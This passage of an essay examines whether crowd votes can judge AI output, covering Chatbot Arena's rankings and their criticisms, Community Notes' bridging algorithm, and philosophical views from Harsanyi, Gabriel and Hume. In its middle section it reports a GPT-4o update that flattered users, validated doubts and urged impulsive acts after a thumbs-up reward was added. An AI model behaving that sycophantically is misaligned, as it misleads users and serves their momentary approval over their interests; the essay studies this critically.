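Some of the errors probably had little to do with taste. The edited models matched the experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time, but for innovativeness only 4% of the time. Random guessing would do better than 4% on a five-point or ten-point scale. The models may have used a different part of the scale from the experts, as Llama did with the toxicity ratings of the shopping chatbot. Having the models pick the more innovative of two proposals would avoid this problem.

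The experts didn't always agree with themselves either. When Lin and colleagues asked them to rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. A model that had matched the first scores perfectly would therefore have matched only 37.5% of the second ones. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the test may have covered as few as eight scores, and a larger test could give very different figures.

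## Deployed systems ranked or trained by their users' votes

Panels are expensive, so companies often rely on votes from whoever uses a product. These voters may be a small and unusual group, but their votes can influence which model a business buys or how a chatbot talks to millions of people who never voted.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Voters can't see how anyone else voted on the same answers, so the herding found on forums is unlikely.

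Arena describes its voters as a diverse global community, including enthusiasts, students and everyday users. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) calls them "model enthusiasts", and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the voters skew towards developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site's public data don't record voters' age or education, so outside researchers can't reweight the votes to match a census.

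The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. A simple average of wins would favour models that faced weak opponents, whereas the formula takes the opponents' scores into account. Arena scales the scores so that a model with a lead of d points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The *Chatbot Arena* slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure of a model. The votes measure only whether visitors to the site liked an answer just after reading it.

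In 2024 the operators introduced a correction for style, because voters tended to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The correction adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ × s).

Here s is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and γ is how much voters reward that difference. The operators estimate γ from all the votes at once, by comparing how often models win when their answers are longer than their opponents' with how often they win when their answers are shorter.

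Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer and that length adds 0.30 to its log-odds of winning, A's corrected lead is about 18 points, and it should win about 53% of votes when the two answers have the same style.

The corrected ranking estimates how people would have voted if the answers had matched in length and formatting. The correction may remove some credit for quality, since an answer can be longer because it contains more useful information. Other ways of pleasing voters, such as flattery, still affect the score unless the operators measure and correct for them too.

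### Testing judges against Arena's voters

LMArena also uses the votes to test judge models. Its *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, with votes by 6,120 people.

On the 5,195 hardest prompts, several models judging together scored highest, at 68.6%. GPT-4o alone scored 67.7%. Always picking the longer answer scored 59.8%, more than half of the way from guessing to the best score. The judges were scored against single votes, so even a perfect judge of this crowd's preferences would score well below 100%.

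A separate part of PPE uses questions with correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Picking the longer answer in that part was right only 46% of the time on average. The two parts use different questions and models, but the contrast suggests that length helps an answer win votes without making it more likely to be correct.

A judge can also rank models much as voters do while often failing to match their choices on individual pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model, matched the voters' choices on only 56.6% of the hard pairs, the lowest figure of the 29 judges. But when LMArena used its verdicts to rank the 20 models, the ranking correlated at 0.95 with the voters' own. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out over thousands of pairs. This judge would be adequate for ranking models, but poor as a verifier that chooses which answer a user sees.

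LMArena then tested whether a judge's score predicts the results of training a model on its verdicts. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each selected preferred answers, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's selections. They put the copies on the site and collected 12,190 votes.

The best copy scored 1216 and the original Llama scored 1178, so the copy should win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers was the best predictor of its copy's score, while its success in ranking models barely predicted that score.

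Accuracy in a judge's weaker categories was a better guide than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a model in training can exploit any subject on which its judge is weak. With only nine reward models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96, and LMArena calculated many correlations.

This experiment is good evidence that a judge fitted to Arena's voters produces models that Arena's voters like. Both the judges and the trained models were tested against those voters' preferences, so the results don't show whether anyone else would like the models.

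### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025 showed how far a company can fit a model to this crowd. Meta reported that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the site, putting it in second place. An "experimental" chat version had earned that score, not the Maverick that people could download.

The experimental version wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI and so competes with LMArena, describes it answering "what time is it?" with bold text and several bulleted options, without giving the time. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers, and tightened its rules. Meta said it experiments with many customised versions of its models. The downloadable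 Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The same crowd judged both versions, so the 30-place difference must come mostly from how Meta had tuned them. A developer can therefore gain a great deal by tuning a model for Arena's voters. But the episode doesn't establish that these voters have unusual taste, because nobody showed the two versions to a sample of the wider public, who might have disliked the emojis or enjoyed them just as much.

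Surge AI's other evidence doesn't settle this either. The company reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the same as flipping a coin, which implies that its judgments were almost unrelated to the voters'. That is hard to reconcile with PPE, where several judges from different companies agreed with the voters about two-thirds of the time. Surge AI may have reviewed an unusual set of votes or applied a much stricter standard.

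### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh and colleagues published a wider criticism of the site. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the release, and another 16 on its separate ranking for models that read images. A developer could test many variants under code names, publish the score of the best one, and keep the rest private.

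Picking the best of many scores tends to exaggerate a model's quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this but report the size of the effect inconsistently. In one place they say that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that both the spread of scores in the simulation and the resulting gain were arbitrary. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. This is plausible if the variants differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high.

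But real variants aren't identical. A company that tests 27 of them also learns which one the voters like best, and new votes won't remove that part of its advantage. LMArena defends this as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument works if "best" means best for Arena's voters, but a developer that serves other people may choose the wrong variant for them.

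Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, as LMArena points out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, which is modest evidence that voters preferred the higher-scoring version.

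Another complaint was about unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data from the site's contests and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9%. Most of the gap between the last two figures arises because the 29.7% excludes fully open-source models, to which Singh and colleagues attribute another 8.9%. Including those models brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

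To estimate how much Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between a copy's answer and a Llama model's.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
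|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena objects that no person voted in this test, and GPT-4o's preferences indeed can't establish how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The comparison with MMLU is also weak evidence that the gains are specific to the Arena, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. A model could learn to write answers that everyone prefers and still get the same MMLU score. A better test would be to have people who don't use the site compare the three copies' answers.

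The crowd also changed over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the share of mathematics and programming questions grew. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operators had listed only 47 as retired. A model that left early keeps a score based on the earlier voters and their questions, so a single ranking can combine the votes of what are in effect different crowds. In a simulation with four models, retiring one of them halfway through a change in the questions altered the order of all four.

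### Arena in late 2026

By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

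Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out rules, as of April 2026, that address some of the criticisms. A developer that shows a model on the site before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which would have prevented the confusion over Maverick. Arena marks scores from before a release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Developers may still test several private variants and publish only the score of the one they release.

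The site therefore still helps developers fit models to its voters, and it says so openly. LMArena told users in June 2025 that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". Arena's *How It Works* says that Arena shares some of users' feedback with developers to help them build better models "for people like you". The votes can help with that, but developers release the models to everyone, including people unlike the voters.

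Arena now also measures whether answers are factual and how well models carry out longer tasks. With its October funding, it introduced an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. This suggests that its operators don't think a ranking by votes already measures those departures.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a similar problem with a much larger group of users when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring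 the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone shares a poor business plan, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main reward gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60, even though the users' preferences haven't changed.

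OpenAI doesn't know how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. It had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent training data, and its early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which is a weaker claim than saying the feedback caused the flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old version to others, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so if people's immediate reactions favoured flattery, it would reward the same fault as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with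 the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

There are two possible explanations for what went wrong. Users who press the thumbs buttons may enjoy flattery more than other users do, or most people may enjoy flattery when they first read it and regret it later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, favours the second explanation, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also points to differences between people, saying that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users.

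The second explanation seems more likely, because ChatGPT's users were a far broader group than Arena's and the A/B test didn't depend only on thumbs ratings. But OpenAI hasn't published the comparisons needed to settle the question. Researchers could ask users who rarely rate replies to rate the same ones as regular raters straight away, then ask both groups again a week later. If only the regular raters liked the flattery at first, the problem was that they didn't represent other users. If both groups liked it at first but later changed their minds, the problem was that the votes were collected too early.

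Training may also have exaggerated a mild preference. People may prefer an encouraging reply to a cold one without wanting constant praise, and a model in training can go well beyond the replies that people rated. The A/B test is some evidence against this, since its users tried the finished update and still seemed to like it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try new versions early. More volunteers would help little if they had the same immediate reactions as other users. The power to block a release is a bigger change because it lets the company overrule users' votes based on its own standard for good behaviour.

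### Community Notes and approval across viewpoints

In its Community Notes program, X (formerly Twitter) tries to correct for who is voting. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If X simply counted the ratings, whichever political side had more volunteers could decide which notes the public saw.

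X instead converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits a model that predicts the rating a person will give a note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

The baseline μ is the same for every rating. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who tend to approve of notes, and the note term iₙ is higher for notes that people of all viewpoints tend to like. The two viewpoint factors, fᵤ for the rater and fₙ for the note, raise the prediction when their signs match and lower it when they differ.

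The algorithm learns the viewpoint factors from patterns in the ratings, without being given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. People who approve of the same disputed notes end up with similar factors. Fitting penalises large note terms more than large viewpoint factors, so where viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the algorithm attributes their approval to viewpoint. X's main test for showing a note to the public is whether its note term reaches about 0.40.

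Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty are in group 1, with a viewpoint factor of +1, and 20 are in group 2, with a factor of −1. The baseline is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and we ignore the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Note | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Overall approval | Note term | Note's viewpoint factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 | Not shown |
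| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | Shown |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for group 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for group 2, which matches the ratings. For note B, it predicts 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for both groups. The majority prefers note A, but its note term is below 0.40 because so much of its approval depends on viewpoint. If group 1 grew to 95 of the 100 raters, A's overall approval would rise to 95%, but its note term would stay at 0.3.

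A Bradley-Terry model would have scored A above B. A developer could estimate each item's note term from a crowd's ratings and train a judge to predict that term instead of the item's average rating. That judge would favour work that people with opposing tastes both like. It would be a poor choice for a developer who wanted to match group 1, since it would reject that group's unanimous favourite.

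The method also has drawbacks. An accurate note can fail because one side refuses to accept it, and most proposed notes never reach the threshold. A single pair of factors captures only the main division among the raters, so a majority could still prevail in disputes that divide them differently. The raters are volunteers, so approval from both sides of this crowd isn't the same as approval from both sides of the public.

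### AI-written notes

In July 2025, X began a trial that lets outside developers' AI systems write Community Notes. People still do all the rating, and an AI-written note must meet the same standard as any other. This reverses the usual arrangement for a judge model, in which the AI does the judging.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by researchers at X and several universities, proposes also using the ratings to train the AI writers. Approval from people who usually disagree would then become a reward, as the thumbs-up did at OpenAI. This should be safer in one respect, because a model would get little reward for pleasing only the larger side.

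But the algorithm discounts only the approval that viewpoint explains. If raters on both sides like notes that sound confident and neutral, that preference stays in the note term, and a model could learn to write in that tone without checking its facts any better. The ratings alone wouldn't reveal this, so X would need people to check a sample of highly rated notes against the evidence, including notes that nobody had complained about.

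## Whether a crowd's preferences can stand in for human values

X can ask people to check a popular Community Note against the evidence, but a developer who wants an AI to judge advice or conduct has no similar way to check whether people have good reason for their preferences. A common answer is that the combined preferences of enough people are the best available guide to values.

### Adding up everyone's preferences

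*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who want AI to follow human preferences. The view has practical appeal because people reveal preferences whenever they choose, so a system can learn them from data, and developers don't have to decide what is good for everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that a system that paid attention to preferences would also avoid doing things nobody wanted.

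There is a mathematical argument too, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before rejecting its conclusion. It rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a utility function can represent each person's preferences, and another can represent the AI's. Suppose also that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever every person does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

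U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi thought everyone's preferences should get equal weight, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each possibility the same chance. On this view, a magazine's readers are a poor substitute for humanity because their votes leave out almost everyone's preferences, and a wider sample includes more of them.

A wider sample would only partly help the forum newcomer with $20,000 to invest. The joke didn't appeal to people outside the forum, but they still preferred the confident promise of 12% a year to the dull advice about the credit card.

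Widening the sample corrects mistakes peculiar to one group, but it makes the majority more certain to repeat a mistake that most people share. If each person independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better reply, a majority of 101 people will choose it about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If a persuasive bad reply lowers each person's chance to 45%, a majority of 101 will choose the better reply only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

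One defense of using preferences is to count only informed ones. The newcomer would reject the 12% promise after learning that nobody can guarantee such a return. Gabriel accepts that this would remove many errors, but a well-informed person who reasons soundly can still want to hurt someone. The developer would also have to decide what people would want if they knew more, so the system would no longer simply record their choices.

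The sum in Harsanyi's theorem requires utilities that can be compared between people, but a vote records only which of two items someone picked. Accepting the theorem therefore gives no reason to treat a vote count as that sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person may have no settled preference between two very different goods, and that comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

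### Which humans?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that "humans in general" exist as a target for alignment. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Miller (2022) argues that people aren't aligned with one another at any level above the individual, so aligning an AI system with all of them will be very hard. One of his examples is a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Another is a system that gives tactical advice to a platoon. The Pentagon may have bought it to win battles with few avoidable casualties, but it learns from the lieutenant and sergeants who use it, and they have their own careers and families to think about. The civilians on the battlefield may have no influence on it.

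In the comments on the essay, one commenter replied that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone, such as by saving someone dying of cancer. Miller answered that there is less agreement than people expect. Many people regard death as natural and good, he wrote, and might see an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil. Another commenter would settle for AI that obeys the relevant authority within the limits of human rights law, which would rule out the worst outcomes without requiring agreement on the best.

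But he also accepted that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. So his argument counts against a complete ranking that everyone shares, but people could still agree on particular comparisons, which are all a judge model makes. This is consistent with the surveys, in which national differences nearly disappeared on everyday prompts.

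The argument also gives less support to aligning with a small crowd than it seems to. If disagreement rules out aligning with humanity, it also rules out aligning with r/WritingPrompts, whose members disagree about stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even one person's preferences change over time and conflict between situations. A developer who treats a forum's majority as a real target has already accepted that partial agreement is enough, and still has to decide how much agreement a judge needs and about what.

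### Standards instead of preferences

Gabriel compares six things an AI system could follow and thinks it is a mistake to make preferences the final target, whoever holds them.

| Target | What the system would do | Why this falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what the person says | King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend something foolish or cruel |
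| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People make choices that harm themselves or others |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Such a person can still have harmful aims |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

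Crowd votes are a form of revealed preference. People make bad choices for themselves. They also have preferences about how others live, including others' private sexual behaviour, and sometimes want others to fail. Gabriel also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may adapt by wanting less. A judge trained on their votes would learn to offer them little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences aren't enough for reliable alignment.

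Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, but *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of them is too vague to use. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when making choices, except those that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about real choices and the criteria behind them. This definition is easier to apply, but people may not be able to state their criteria well, as the experiment with nine experts' scores for business proposals suggested.

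Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person and may refuse to harm others. Votes are still useful as evidence of whether an answer meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers often use votes this way already, because annotators who pick the more truthful of two answers are applying a standard of truthfulness.

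Developers go wrong when they use votes on one question to answer another. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are a fair measure of enjoyment, but they don't show what users would think after considering the law and the copyright holders, who might reasonably demand a veto. Similarly, if most of the annotators rating harmful language don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a judge trained on their average rating will miss the tropes too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest favouring annotators whom the harm would affect directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

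Under this approach, readers' votes may come close to being the standard for a caption judge, if its role is to find captions that the magazine's readers will enjoy. But a financial adviser's role includes being honest about risk, and the promise of 12% a year fails that standard no matter how many people vote for it.

People might never agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, and that a system could follow norms people would agree to if they bargained. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own, which works well for jokes and stories. Relying on hypothetical agreement is less convincing, because somebody has to work out what people would agree to and may be tempted to conclude that they would agree with the developer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues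 also concede that disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation when AI systems seriously harm others.

Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about morality, even if someone discovers the truth about it. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles. People could adopt principles that they already share for different reasons, perhaps including basic human rights. They could ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could debate and vote. But apparent agreement can be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what the principles meant.

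### Hume's better judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed the same thing about literary criticism in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, he observed, but critics turn out to mean different things by these words when they discuss particular works. Hume thought beauty was a feeling in the observer, but he still held that some tastes are better than others. He considered it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton.

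Hume's solution was that some people are better placed to judge than others. A good critic has good sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He took the joint verdict of such critics as the standard of taste. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone else laughs at them and would have outvoted them, but they are proved right when someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

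Hume's readers have often accused him of arguing in a circle, by defining good art as what good critics approve and good critics as those who approve good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, reviews the usual replies:

- Peter Kivy argued that we can recognise most of the marks, including good sense and freedom from prejudice, without first knowing which works are good. Windsor agrees about those two but not about delicacy, which involves having the right feelings about a work.
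- Jeffrey Wieand pointed out that good critics might exist even if nobody could identify them. The standard would then be useless in practice.
- James Noxon accepted the circle as a description of history, since art lovers preserve great works and earn their reputations by appreciating them. That may explain how some tastes gained authority, but it doesn't justify it.

Windsor thinks the test of time solves this problem. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London, so we can identify some good works without consulting experts. We can derive rough rules from those works, then test critics by whether they notice smaller faults under those rules. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, for instance, one disciple's receding hand is too large. A critic who notices this fault, and similar ones elsewhere, has shown some delicacy.

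The test is not very reliable. Caravaggio himself fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and admirers rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a further objection, that identifying the marks of a good critic requires value judgments, such as whether the critic has made the right comparisons, so the circle may become an endless regress. Windsor also doubts that the same marks suit every art, since some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated. He suggests that each "world" of shared taste could have its own principles and good critics.

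Hume's argument supports an expert panel over a crowd only if the panel's members have the qualities he describes, which a job title doesn't guarantee. A developer could test for some of these qualities by planting flaws in texts to see who finds them, or by asking people to judge the same work twice. Agreement among panel members, such as the trained writers who compared human and AI prose, is weaker evidence of these qualities because a shared prejudice could also produce it.

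Hume's essay also gives reasons to improve the crowd's votes. He distrusted first readings because they are hurried and because some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon grow dull. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users may have had the same short-lived appeal. If Windsor is right about the test of time, good critics ultimately get their authority from a very large crowd spread over many centuries.

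Good critics can also disagree without any of them being at fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could settle which preference was best. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the critics' joint verdict includes these blameless differences. If so, a developer who averages a panel's scores loses part of the verdict, because the average doesn't show where the critics differ.

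In Hume's essay, humour is the best argument for local taste. He remarked that comedy doesn't pass easily from one age or nation to another, and he wanted a critic to judge a speech from the position of its intended audience. His ideal judge of New Yorker captions would try to read them as the magazine's readers do. It would overrule their votes if they had read carelessly or missed the joke, but not because other people laugh at different things.

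Even if better critics exist, people may have good reason to keep their own taste. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines an ideal critic offering to perfect the taste of Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. Oliver worries about what he would lose, and Riggle thinks the danger is that he would lose his attachment to works that matter to him. Riggle sees nothing obviously wrong with everyone finding beauty in the same places, which Alexander Nehamas had called a nightmare. The argument is about individuals, but forum members can be attached to their kind of story too, which gives a developer some reason to serve the taste they already have.

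### From jokes to moral questions

Hume did not extend this tolerance to morals. He would forgive an old poem for its strange customs, as he would forgive the ruffs in an ancestor's portrait, but not for its cruelty if the poet showed no disapproval. He justified the difference by appealing to the critic's confidence in his own moral standard, which is a poor safeguard. In the same essay, Hume called the Koran "wild and absurd" and took most of his models from Greece, Rome and modern Europe.

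Harm to outsiders is a better reason for the difference. A forum that prefers puns to satire harms nobody, but one that upvotes jokes demeaning a minority may harm people who never visit it. Some questions about humour are therefore also moral questions. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Applied to a joke judge, the principle would let the forum's members decide which harmless jokes are funniest, but not decide alone which jokes are harmless. It also matters how people use the judge, because using it to rank posts within the forum mostly affects members, while using it to train a public chatbot spreads their taste to all the chatbot's users.

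People can also avoid a crowd's taste more easily than a public decision. A reader who dislikes what r/WritingPrompts rewards can find stories elsewhere. Tang and colleagues consider offering several judges of art with different tastes and letting users choose between them, although someone would have to manage the judges and ensure fair access. A choice of judges doesn't solve another of their examples, in which a city council can afford to upgrade a hospital or restore a polluted river, but not both. A resident who needs the hospital can't pick a different budget. Moving to another city is expensive, and the toddler in Miller's household can't leave at all.

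The third difference is whether a group claims to be right or only to like something. If one forum prefers puns and another prefers satire, two judges can each match their own forum without contradicting each other. But if most people in one country think the state should punish people for their religion, and most people in another think this is wrong, the majorities contradict each other, and judges that match them would only repeat the disagreement.

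Art falls in between. As Riggle notes, Kant held that anyone who calls something beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree. A reader who rates a caption "funny" may likewise mean more than "I laughed". A developer could find out by asking voters whether someone who disagreed with their rating would be mistaken.

Gabriel thinks developers can leave open whether moral opinions are only likes and dislikes that people hold more firmly, since in practice an AI system would have to follow people's beliefs about value whether or not moral facts exist. The other two differences don't depend on the answer either, because a person in prison for their religion suffers and can't leave regardless.

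Political decisions can still be local. As Gabriel notes, majority voting tends to let more people live under rules they have endorsed. It can also make a decision legitimate, but only if the people who must live with the result get a vote. The city's residents can decide how to spend their own budget, but if towns downstream drink from the same river, they should have a say about the pollution. People who happen to vote on a website have no such authority over anyone else.

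Gabriel also gives reasons why even a whole society's values may not be enough. Oppressive practices can have wide local support, decent groups with different moral views can come into conflict, and an AI system may operate across borders. Even a vote by all of humanity could be wrong, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same.

A developer can still train a judge to predict a community's moral or political votes, and the predictions may be useful. The council could use such a judge to estimate how residents would divide over the hospital and the river. Letting the judge set the budget would require the residents' consent, which accurate predictions of their earlier votes can't replace.
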